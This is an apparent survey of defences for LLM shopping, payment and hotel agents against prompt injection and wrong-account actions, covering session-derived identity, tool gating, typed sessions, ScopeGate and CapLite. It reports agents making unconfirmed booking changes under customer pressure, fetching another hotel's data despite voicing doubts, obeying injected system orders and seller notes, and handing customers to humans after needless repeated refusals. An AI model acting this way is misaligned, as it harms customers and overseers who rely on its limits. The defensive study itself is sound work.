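Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call agents built this way immune to prompt injection. Their argument is based on the design rather than on measurements, and it is convincing for text in tool results. It doesn't cover Ana's own message, which could contain something harmful that she copied from a website. The model may also choose the wrong action, but it can only choose from the list, so the designer can judge every possible choice in advance. This is harder when actions have blanks to fill in, because the designer has to judge every value the server would accept.

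The pattern also removes much of what makes a language model useful. The model can't notice that only half an order arrived and suggest a partial refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that, for an assistant that organizes a user's files, fixed commands would lose most of the benefit of having a model search the files.

### Hiding tools that the task doesn't need

A less drastic approach keeps a larger set of tools but shows the model only some of them at a time. Capability gating means deciding which tools a model can call at all. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes each tool by the facts it needs and produces, and leaves out tools that are irrelevant or premature, mainly to keep the model from getting distracted.

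*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) adapts the method for safety by adding a condition for risky tools. Let s be the set of facts established so far, R the facts a tool needs, and A the authorizations it requires. A risky tool is visible to the model only when it lies on the preferred route to the goal and s contains both R and A. For a refund, R might be "order found" and A "courier confirms loss".

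The system also penalizes risk when it chooses between routes. Each call adds 1 to a route's penalty, and at the default setting an irreversible call adds a further 8. One irreversible call therefore counts as much as nine read-only calls, so the system takes the longer, safer route if there is one.

The defence depends on who can add to s. If the assistant could record "courier confirms loss" after reading it in a seller's note, the seller could unlock the refund tool. Iyer and Babu tested this kind of forgery, and their defence failed. When only trusted software could record an authorization, the defence blocked the targeted attacks on hidden high-risk tools, with the same pattern across seven models. The server must also refuse to run a hidden tool if the model calls it by name. Even then, Iyer and Babu warn, the method does not prevent the model from passing bad arguments to a tool it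 is allowed to see.

A tool can also stay available too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes withdrawing temporary authority when the reason for it ends. After Ana's refund, the assistant no longer needs the refund tool, and a note it reads while changing her delivery address shouldn't be able to trigger another refund.

Zhu and Wang measured the effect of hiding tools without other checks. Their system turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate, a server-side record of which kinds of action the request justifies and on which items. The certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. The server uses it first to filter the tool list and then to check the arguments of each call.

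Three models with freely downloadable weights each attempted 54 attack tasks. With the full tool list, the models proposed something unsafe in 50%, 89% and 93% of tasks. Filtering the list lowered this to 44%, 59% and 70%. A model can still call a visible tool with arguments that go beyond the user's request, such as creating a record for $2,350 when the user said $23.50. When the server also checked the arguments, it accepted none of the unsafe proposals.

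The results were more mixed when models also wrote the certificates and their calls went through the complete system. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action took effect, but the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 24 of those drafts, the amount exceeded what the user had asked for. In an earlier test, models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of requests but the exact items in only 18% to 58%. Yagubyan found a similar gap between choosing a procedure and filling in its details.

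Usefulness suffered severely. In 108 trials with harmless requests, the system completed none without review. It produced a draft in 36, and in 67 others the model made a malformed call. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a system that never finishes anything would also have none. When Zhu and Wang rescored the trials under stricter limits, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They ran no comparison without certificates, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the restrictions and how much from the models' trouble with the interface. The tasks were also synthetic, and Zhu and Wang themselves decided what counted as a correct certificate.

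### Tools that appear only after a step

Some rules concern the order of events in a conversation. An airline may require its agent to describe a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that enforces such rules through typed sessions. The developer divides the conversation into states and declares which tools are legal in each one. On every turn, the library shows the model only the legal tools and rejects any other call before it can have an effect.

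In one example, a refund agent starts with only one tool, which verifies the customer's identity. If verification succeeds, a tool for proposing a refund replaces the first one. Once the model has proposed an amount, only a person can approve or reject it. The library will not run a set of states that contains a dead end, so there is always a permitted way to finish.

Sikaroudi tested the approach on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the agent. The standard agent had a written rule about confirmation and access to all its tools throughout. The Concordat agent could look things up at any time, but it received the tools for changing bookings only when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". τ-bench's customers are normally cooperative, so Sikaroudi told them to respond to the agent's first request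 to confirm a change with something like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Concordat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unconfirmed change | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Tasks passed | 112 of 128 | 105 of 128 | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent never broke the rule, so the written instruction would have seemed sufficient in a test without pressure. The benchmark's score also missed most of the violations in the first Haiku run under pressure. Of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, 8 still earned full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Other violations had worse results, such as when GPT-4.1, told to "just do it", created a booking that the customer had never asked for.

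Sikaroudi points out that Concordat had zero violations by construction, because the software that released the tools and the measure of violations used the same test for "yes". The informative figures are the standard agent's failures and the tasks passed. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the unconfirmed changes, and in all but two cases the customer had either pushed back or confirmed nothing.

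The test for "yes" would also accept "yes, but not that one". A "yes" to one change makes every tool for changing bookings available until the customer's next message, so a model could get agreement to a new seat and then cancel the flight. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button. Tying the button to one particular change would also prevent the model from using that approval to make a different change.

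Neither difference in tasks passed was statistically significant, but the restriction may still lower the pass rate. Haiku passed seven fewer tasks with Concordat, and a rough calculation from the paired results suggests the true loss could be about 12 percentage points.

The standard Haiku agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule and made the change. Sikaroudi attributes these failures to what the model did when it couldn't act, rather than to the restriction itself. He then added three sentences to the instructions, telling the model that pushback is no reason to transfer the customer and that it should restate the change and ask again. With GPT-4.1 and the new instructions, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent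 transferred 11. This is encouraging, but the model changed at the same time as the instructions, so the experiment can't show that the three sentences made the difference.

The loss was far smaller than in Zhu and Wang's trials, probably in part because Sikaroudi's rule was the same for every conversation, while Zhu and Wang had a model work out new limits for each request. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

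### Requests that nobody foresaw

A fixed set of actions can serve only the requests that its designer anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation, and note that a chatbot with a list of permitted requests will block a harmless one if no developer thought of it. Ana might want half her refund on her card and half as a voucher for her sister, which a capable model with a general payment tool could probably arrange. As models improve, a fixed set of actions leaves more of their abilities unused.

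For refunds and bills, this objection seems weaker than it first appears, because a shop's website already offers a fixed set of actions and customers with unusual requests already have to contact an employee. The chatbot that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe takes only actions that customers could take on the website themselves. It makes those actions easier to request, and it can still explain the options or write up an unusual request for the staff. However, each transfer takes an employee's time, and the Haiku runs suggest that a model may give up on customers it could have helped.

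The objection is stronger for open-ended work such as programming, where nobody can list the useful actions in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so they recommend building agents for particular applications.

If a designer adds one general tool for whatever the specific tools don't cover, the reachable effects will include everything that tool can do, and the specific tools will no longer limit the model. It is safer to record the requests the assistant turns away and build specific tools for the common ones, working out the reachable effects again each time. For example, if the shop adds a voucher tool for Ana's sister, the assistant could refund $50 for order 812 and then issue a $50 voucher for the same parcel, unless the server counts both toward one limit.

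## Why should the user's identity come from the session?

The limits on refunds and bills in Ana's shop only work if the server identifies the right account. If the refund tool is written as refund(customer_id, order_id), the model supplies the customer as well as the order. If it is written as refund(order_id), the model supplies only the order, and the server reads the customer from Ana's login. The second version uses session-derived identity, meaning the server takes the user or account from a verified login and never from the model's arguments.

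Suppose Ana is customer 3307, and the seller claims in a note on order 812 that order 977 needs a refund too. Order 977 belongs to customer 4120. If the tool takes a customer ID from the model, the model can call refund(4120, 977). A server that checks only whether the order belongs to the named customer will accept this call, because the model supplied both values and they match. If the tool takes the customer's identity from the session instead, the server looks for order 977 among Ana's orders, doesn't find it and refuses.

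An application has broken object-level authorization when it accepts an identifier that the client controls without ensuring that the client may act on the object. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) uses this standard name for the mistake, which web programmers made long before language models existed.

A developer could fix the first tool by checking that customer_id matches the logged-in user. But if Ana has only one account, only one value would pass the check, so the model doesn't need to supply it. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in values the developer's code already has. Its example is a refund tool with no arguments, where code passes the order number from an earlier menu. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security.

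### When the conversation establishes identity

Some assistants have no login, so they ask customers who they are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* how this can go wrong without an attacker. They used the retail tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark whose airline tasks Sikaroudi used. One of its tools finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two customers in the original benchmark share both, so in each of 87 tasks Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first.

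When the tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 models changed that person's account in 23% of conversations and revealed some of that person's data in 93%. Two newer models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. Zhao and colleagues created these collisions on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often real shops change the wrong account.

A lookup tool that returned every matching profile reduced wrong changes to about 5%, but agents often read both profiles and revealed the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations. Hiding the house numbers nearly eliminated wrong changes, but in 64% of eligible conversations the agent read out the other customer's street name while asking which address was right. The most successful tool required the customer's street and returned nothing until it matched. This ruled out wrong changes for a truthful customer who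 knew her street, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name.

However, a street address isn't a secret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knew the address could get a result from their check, so a real deployment needs authentication. A tool that looked up a saved card by email address would need it for the same reason.

Models are also bad at verifying a customer's identity. *KC-Bench* (2026) found that agents in a simulated shop often missed explicit conflicts between the details a customer gave and the shop's records, whether the customer had one simple request or three complex ones. It recommends that production systems check identity in the tools or the services behind them. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), Llama 3.2 came to treat a user as trusted without receiving any credential, although it still refused to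 reveal API keys and other secrets.

A verified session can also begin partway through a conversation. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates an electricity company's phone line. The agent asks for an account number, a full name and one more detail, such as the amount of the last bill. A tool checks these against the records and stops accepting attempts after three failures. Once the caller passes, the other tools act on the verified account and ignore any other account the model specifies.

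Across fourteen voice systems, agents respected the access restriction in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes in only 54.8%. The 99.0% figure overstates how well the agents complied, because the tools refused access before verification anyway, and a call could count as a success even if the caller never passed verification. The 54.8% figure shows that much can still go wrong when the server has the right account.

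### From login to database filter

On the web, a signed token usually carries the user's identity from the login to the server. A token is a piece of text containing claims, such as who the user is and when the token expires, along with a signature made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Auth0, a company that provides login services, publishes example code for using tokens with agents, and Baig and colleagues describe how a hotel-management system uses a token's claims to filter its database. Combining the two, Ana's refund would go like this:

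1. Ana types her password. The login service checks it and issues a token that contains her customer number, the name of the service that issued it and the name of the service it is for.
2. Her browser sends the token with her chat message. The shop's application keeps the token and gives the model only the message.
3. The model proposes refund(812). The tool schema has no place for a customer number.
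4. The application attaches the token to the call.
5. The server checks the signature against the login service's published keys, and checks that the issuer and the intended recipient are correct. It discards any claim about the customer's identity that arrives elsewhere in the request.
6. The server reads 3307 from the token and asks the database for order 812 *where the customer is 3307*. If the database finds no such order, the refund stops.

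In Auth0's instructions, "the agent" that receives the token is the software around the model. In one example, a tool that looks up the user's profile has an empty schema, and its code takes the token from the session when it runs.

If someone changed 3307 to 4120 in the token, the signature would no longer match. Baig and colleagues sent the hotel system seven kinds of bad request, including one with an unsigned token and one with a token to which they had added hotels without signing it again. The server rejected all seven. The test included no valid token, so it showed only that the server refuses bad requests.

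A server can also misread a token whose signature is valid. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their code accepted digits from any script. The server could have treated two groups as the same hotel even though an administrator saw different names, one in Latin digits and one in Arabic-Indic digits. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

This sequence assumes that the model can reach the shop only through its tools. If the model could also use a browser in which Ana is logged in, the browser would attach her login to any request the model made there.

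### One login, several accounts

Now suppose Ana also manages shop accounts for her mother and the café where she works. Her entitlement, everything her login lets her reach, covers three accounts, so the login alone doesn't determine which one she means. A natural solution is to give each tool an account argument and have the server check that Ana may use that account.

Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorization. Let E(p) be the set of accounts that user p may reach. The server accepts a request that names account t if t is in E(p) and refuses it otherwise.

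This works for an ordinary program because t comes from the program's code. If Ana clicks on the café's account, the page sends the café's number, and an attacker who wants a different number has to change the program or steal her login. When a language model supplies t, the value depends on all the text the model has read. A seller's note on one of Ana's own orders could lead the model to send the café's number and redirect the café's parcels. The server would allow this because Ana is authorized to act for the café.

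Baig and colleagues write the result as a formula for the data that an attacker can reach through the user's agent:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

Rows(t) is all the records of account t, and ⋃ pools the records of every account in the set. If Ana has 40 orders, her mother 15 and the café 900, one successful injection during a chat about Ana's own orders lets an attacker reach 955 orders instead of 40.

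For a customer with a single account, the entitlement check is enough to keep the model out of other people's orders. The check becomes less useful as a user's access widens. If the shop's support staff may open any customer's account, the check rules out almost nothing for them.

### The stochastic deputy

The term "stochastic deputy" has a three-part definition, and Ana's assistant meets all of it:

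1. The deputy has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which to use.
2. Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input may lead to different selections.
3. Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text there can compete with the user's own instructions.

The lack of any guarantee about a model's selection matters more than the randomness that the word "stochastic" emphasizes. A model at temperature 0 might make the same selection every time, and a seller's note could still determine that selection. Chethan's model invented station names at that setting. Randomness mainly makes tests less informative.

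Since nobody can make the deputy choose correctly, Baig and colleagues take the choice away from it. Their paper is about systems with many tenants, which are customers whose data share one database. In their case each tenant is a hotel. The design has five properties, which they call invariants:

1. Interface invariance: no tool has an argument that selects a hotel.
2. Cryptographic context binding: the server learns which hotels a user may reach only from a token whose signature it has verified.
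3. Enforcement relocation: a layer below the tools adds the hotel filter to every query, so a programmer who writes a new tool can't forget it.
4. Transitive scope closure: the filter covers every table that a query draws on, including the ones it joins to the first.
5. Egress minimization: all results pass through one function that masks personal data.

The fourth property is easy to overlook because a query for a hotel's reservations may also fetch guests' details from a registry that all the hotels share, and a filter on reservations doesn't restrict the registry. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, 15.72% of the rows in one such link pointed to a record from a different hotel. Every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. The fifth property limits what the model receives even from permitted records by masking telephone numbers and shortening dates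 of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because a receptionist needs to know who is arriving.

These properties confine the model. No tool argument names a hotel, so the model's calls can't affect which hotels the server uses. The token determines those hotels, and the filter restricts every row to them.

Baig and colleagues don't claim to have proved that their software always behaves this way. The argument fails if code reaches the database by another route, if an administrator grants a user access to the wrong hotel, or if something alters the list of hotels while a database connection is open. It also fails if the software reuses one user's connection for another. They suspect that a programmer trying to speed up the system is likely to reintroduce this reuse, because their software opens a new connection for each request, which added about 0.64 seconds.

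### Two places for the filter

The hotel filter can sit in the database or in the application. In the database version, the filter is built into views, which are stored queries that behave like tables, and the application has permission to read only those views. In the application version, every query must go through one module that adds the filter and rejects handwritten queries.

| | Filter in the database | Filter in the application |
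|---|---|---|
| What the company must change | The production database | Only its own application |
| If a programmer forgets the filter | The views apply it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| If code gets around the filter | The database refuses the query | The code can read every hotel's data |

Both versions protect against forgetfulness, which Baig and colleagues consider the more common failure in practice, but they differ in what a bypass can expose. In the application version, the program's database account can still read everything, so a single piece of code that opens its own connection exposes every hotel's data. The database version also has a weakness on MySQL, the database used here, because the application can overwrite the variable that holds the user's list of hotels.

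The production system uses the application version because changing the main database needs separate approval. Baig and colleagues tested the database version only on a local copy, where it blocked direct queries as intended. The application version is weaker, and it was also slower for users with many hotels. At 20 hotels, its query took about 10 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the kind of query the database version would use. They attribute most of the difference to a missing index, so another company might not see the same slowdown.

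### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the first invariant by changing only the tool and its instructions. In each trial, an agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels and was currently working on one. In the first of three arms, the tool for fetching reservations had a hotel argument, and the server checked it correctly against the user's entitlement. In the second, the tool had no hotel argument and the session supplied the hotel. The third arm was the same as the first, plus a written rule that the agent must never retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asked.

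The agents received four types of request. One was a harmless control. In another, the user gave a plausible pretext, asking for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. The other two were injections: a message disguised as a privileged system order, and an instruction hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that any tool result contained a record from a hotel other than the working one.

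There were eight model configurations: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. For the plausible pretext, the results were:

| | Validated hotel argument | No hotel argument | Validated argument and written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 56 | 33 |
| Trials in which the agent visibly tried to read another hotel's data | 26 | 24 | 0 |
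| Trials in which the tool served another hotel's data on request | 26 | 0 | 0 |

With the validated argument, agents tried to fetch the other hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials (63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 76%). The server accepted every attempt because the user did have access to that hotel. The other 15 trials were all of GPT-5.6, which declined each time. Several agents raised doubts about whether they were allowed to fetch the data and then fetched it anyway.

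Without the argument, the agent could not name another hotel in any call. The count of 24 attempts is a minimum because some set-ups gave the agent no way to express the request, so there was nothing to record. In 12 of the 56 trials, the agent reached another hotel's data outside the interface because the test's session record was unprotected.

The two injections gave very different results across models. These are the leaks with the validated argument:

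| Model | Plausible pretext | False system order | Instruction in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude resisted every obvious attack but complied with every polite request. GPT-5.4 mini followed every false system order, while the newer GPT-5.6 followed none. If a company relied on its model to refuse, switching models could therefore strengthen or weaken its protection. If the server validated the argument, it would accept the same calls from either model.

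With the written rule, there were no leaks in 33 trials, which gives an upper confidence bound of 10% on the leak rate. But those trials involved only Claude and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had declined the pretext even without the rule, so its 15 trials provide little evidence about whether the rule works. Claude's results are more useful, because it leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. Those 18 trials alone give an upper bound of about 18%. Baig and colleagues didn't test the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that most often obeyed injected instructions.

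A similar caution applies to the injections in the arm without the argument and the arm with the written rule, where no leaks were reported in 108 trials. Those trials also used only Claude and GPT-5.6, neither of which had leaked under injection in the first arm. The result for the arm without the argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because the tool could not have served the request whatever the model did.

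The experiment provides little evidence about usefulness because only three trials used the harmless control. Every trial also involved reading data rather than moving money. The same entitlement check would accept a refund from the wrong account, but models may handle refunds more carefully than reports, so the 63% may not apply to payments.

### Who selects the working account?

The paper's formal goal, which Baig and colleagues call scope confinement, is weaker than what the experiment measures. It requires that, for any sequence of calls, every record returned belongs to some hotel in the user's entitlement. The arm with the validated argument already meets this goal, since all 26 leaks were records the user was entitled to see. They counted as leaks only because she was working on a different hotel.

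Some of the 26 may have been harmless, since the request came in the user's own message and a manager of three hotels may well want to compare them. The trials show that an entitlement check can't keep a model within the current task, but not that the task should always be limited to one hotel.

The gap between the goal and the experiment also matters to a designer, because removing the account argument limits the agent to one account only if the session is already limited to that account. In the design Baig and colleagues describe, the token lists every hotel the user may reach, and the filter lets all of them through. In the experiment, the agent was kept to one hotel because the session supplied only the working hotel. If Ana's token lists three accounts, refund(order_id) will accept any of the 955 orders, even without an account argument.

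Someone has to select one account before the tools can be limited to it. In Baig and colleagues' design, when a tool needs a single hotel, an earlier tool lists the permitted hotels and the server checks the selection against the entitlement. If the model makes that selection, the design is equivalent to letting the model supply the account as an argument and validating it, and a seller's note can influence the selection as easily as it could influence the argument.

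It is safer for Ana to select the account herself, from a menu on the shop's page. The server records her choice in the session, and every tool acts on that account until she changes it. The assistant can then reach only that account's data, rather than the data of every account in E(p). A malicious note might lead the assistant to ask Ana to switch accounts, but the assistant has no tool for switching them itself. Similarly, when a support employee opens a customer's ticket, the server could limit the session to that customer.

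Taking identity from the session is somewhat less convenient for Ana. She can't ask for a summary of spending across all three accounts unless the shop builds a tool for it, ideally one that can read totals but can't issue refunds. She also has to remember which account is active. If she forgets, the assistant will work on the wrong one, and it will look as though she approved.

Another option is to infer the account from the user's request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that ties authority to the specific task the user requested, so that a server can verify that a value came from that task and not from an injection. This could allow a comparison when Ana really asks for one. But something has to interpret her words, and the models that did this for Zhu and Wang often got the exact items wrong. A menu seems more dependable for a choice among three accounts.

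Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal limits reads to hotels the user is entitled to access, not necessarily to the one intended for a session. The system is a commercial product of Fandaqah, a Saudi company that employs three of the four authors, and they withhold the numbers of hotels, users and records as commercially sensitive. They offer cleaned data and example code on request, with restrictions. Outsiders therefore can't easily check figures such as the 15.72%, or judge how many users have access to several hotels. The paper does report many results unfavorable to the system, including several corrections of the authors' own earlier claims. The case for removing the hotel argument from the tools depends least on the withheld data, because anyone can read a tool schema and see whether it lets the model name a hotel.

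### Authorization outside the model in VIVID

*VIVID* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar approach with less emphasis on the tool schema. Its agent helps employees of a state-owned tourism company in China with tasks such as approving orders. When the model proposes a call, a gateway between the model and the company's services looks up the logged-in employee's role and department. It checks them against the company's rules for that resource and operation, and adds the authorization information to the call before it runs. Employees can correct details such as a date range while the agent works, but neither they nor the model can see or change the authorization information.

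In this design, the model's arguments can't give an employee access to an order that her role doesn't cover. But the gateway doesn't determine which permitted order she meant, so if her role covers every order in her department, the model can pick any of them. This is the same problem Ana has with three accounts.

The agent seems likely to make wrong choices when no one is checking its work. In a test of 283 requests, it completed 59% correctly from start to finish. Even when it chose the right tool, its arguments exactly matched the reference answer only 81% of the time. An earlier version of the system processed 2,375 orders in three months with a final error rate below 1%, but only after employees had checked and corrected its work. Most of that accuracy probably came from the employees, since the gateway would have accepted a wrong order as long as they had permission to change it.

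Fang and colleagues' deployment shows that a company can keep authorization away from the model and still get useful work done. They leave measuring how well the authorization withstands an attacker to future work, so there is no security result to compare with the hotel trials.

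## Who checks the values the model still chooses?

Even when the server takes the account from Ana's login, the model has to fill in some arguments. Ana has several orders, so the model must choose the one she means. If one of two items arrived broken, the model must supply the partial refund amount. If Ana wants to pay a plumber for the first time, the plumber's account number won't be on any list of registered payees, so it has to come from somewhere else.

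A type check can't confirm that the account number is the right one, because a thief's account number has the right format too. Capability gating can't confirm it either, since the assistant needs a payment tool. Mellafe Zuvic contrasts capability gating with per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call may run with its actual argument values. If the application runs every well-formed call without this authorization, the model's output in effect determines who gets paid.

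### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with frameworks, libraries that pass a model's tool calls to the functions that carry them out. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to Stripe's payment functions. He looked for a check that applies fixed rules to the values in each call and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All these frameworks let developers limit which tools a model can use, but none performs such a check by default.

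LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks the argument types, and runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but this code isn't a mandatory veto. They can also require a person's approval, but they have to set that up themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with keys with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

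To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system. He doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability, because the frameworks leave these checks to the developer. This is partly unavoidable because framework makers can't know which accounts a shop trusts. They could still block payment tools from running until the developer supplies a rule, so that forgetting the rule would cause an error instead of allowing a theft.

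The missing check matters only if models attempt such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.189. The mean rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models, which a company might well choose to handle a large volume of customer chats. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1 for GPT-4o mini.

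The wording of the attack also mattered. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted 2.7% of the unauthorized actions when the planted text simply demanded them, and 45.9% when the text tied them to the task. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not companies' financial losses, and the difference between the two averages has no confidence interval.

### A $50 refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. Suppose the shop's policy permits refunds on Ana's own orders, up to $100 each. When the model proposes a $50 refund on order 812, ScopeGate goes through these stages:

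1. Scope: it looks for the refund tool in the policy. A tool that the policy doesn't mention, or a misspelled name, stops here.
2. Authorization: it compares 812 with the permitted order numbers, which the shop's software loaded from its own records. An order number from outside the set stops here, however well-formed it is.
3. Money ceiling: it checks that 50 is an ordinary finite number between 0 and 100.
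4. Idempotency: it checks that the shop's software has attached an idempotency key.
5. Default: it allows the call only if every earlier stage has passed. An error inside ScopeGate counts as a refusal.

An early version of the third stage had a bug. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than $100 lets NaN through. The corrected rule allows an amount only if it is finite, at least zero and at most $100, which rules out both NaN and negative refunds.

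The whole policy has to come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out indirect influence, so a developer can't have a model draft the list of approved accounts beforehand. Otherwise, text that corrupted the tool call could also corrupt the list used to check it.

Some bad refunds would still get past ScopeGate. Its refund ceiling is set per tool, not per order, so a $100 refund on Ana's $50 order would pass. A second $50 refund with a new idempotency key would also pass, because ScopeGate checks only that a key is present. The refund function itself has to look up the order's price and how much the shop has already refunded.

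In tests, ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it with tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and altered tool names. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the attacker each time why ScopeGate had refused. The attacker made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test.

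One author produced these results, using simulated payments and tests he built for his own program. The prepared attempts had already exposed the NaN bug, so the score of 0 out of 48 comes from a program he had repaired using the same tests. Ten harmless calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks honest customers.

The better reason to trust ScopeGate is that its rules are ordinary code, which injected text can't change. Comparing a value with a fixed list works well when the right answer is known in advance, as in the payout tests, where the merchant had exactly one approved account. But the shop can't list a plumber Ana won't find until next week.

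### Asking where a value came from

When nobody can list the values in advance, software can check where a value came from (its provenance). The assistant may use the plumber's account number if Ana typed it into her message, but not if it appeared only in a stranger's email.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea. Its software treats an argument as an authority field unless the tool schema shows that it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options. Payees, amounts, account numbers and web addresses are authority fields. Each one must exactly match a value in the user's request, or the user must confirm it.

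Suppose Ana writes, "Pay $180 to Brook Plumbing, account 20417." CapLite would handle the payment like this:

1. The model sees only Ana's message and the tool descriptions, and commits to a list of actions that change something. Here the list has one payment. Nothing the model reads later can add to it.
2. The model looks up any information it still needs, using tools that can only read.
3. If the plan left a value open, ordinary code extracts possible values from what the model has read. The model picks one of them but can't write its own.
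4. Before the payment runs, code compares the account and the amount with Ana's message. A request that mentions $100 does not justify a payment of $1.

A hidden instruction to pay account 90662 would fail at step 4. But the comparison doesn't check what role a value plays in the message. If Ana writes, "Pay them $180, not the $1,800 they first quoted," both amounts appear in her request, so both would pass. CapLite would then depend on the plan from step 1 to contain the right amount. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the model could add actions after reading outside text. In that test, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded because the attacker's goal used values the user had mentioned.

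Dates are also unprotected. An attacker could therefore delay Ana's payment, though not redirect it.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They used 15 models with freely downloadable weights, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against models using CapLite, while 16.7% succeeded against the same models without a defence. But under attack, the agents completed only 29.0% of tasks with CapLite, compared with 50.2% without it.

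Much of this loss came from small models that planned badly. In tests without attacks, 43% of CapLite's failures had a wrong or missing action in the plan. Requests for confirmation accounted for another 8% to 12%, because they counted as failures when nobody in the test answered them. A real customer could answer, so these requests would probably cause fewer tasks to fail, but they would take up her time.

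### Who writes the rules?

CapLite uses fixed code to derive its rules from tool schemas. In other systems, a person or a model writes the rules, which affects both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, corrects the weakness in the two-model design described earlier, where the planning model can pass along an account number copied from a malicious note. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planning model writes the steps as a short program, and special software runs it while recording which values each new value came from. If the assistant extracts an address from an email, the software marks the address as coming from that email. A rule for the email tool can then allow only known recipients and make the assistant ask about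 any others.

People have to write and maintain those rules. Willison says that making users think about security policies leaves him "deeply nervous". Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that each tool has its own rule written in code, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent or duplicate rules. They suggest shared rules, with lighter checks for reading data and full checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. They do not test that combination with CaMeL.

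*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a model write the rules for each request. This model sees only the user's message and trusted descriptions of the tools. It records which tools are permitted, where each sensitive argument may come from, and how many times each action may run. Ordinary code then checks every call against this record. If the agent needs an action that the record omits, a separate model decides whether to permit it.

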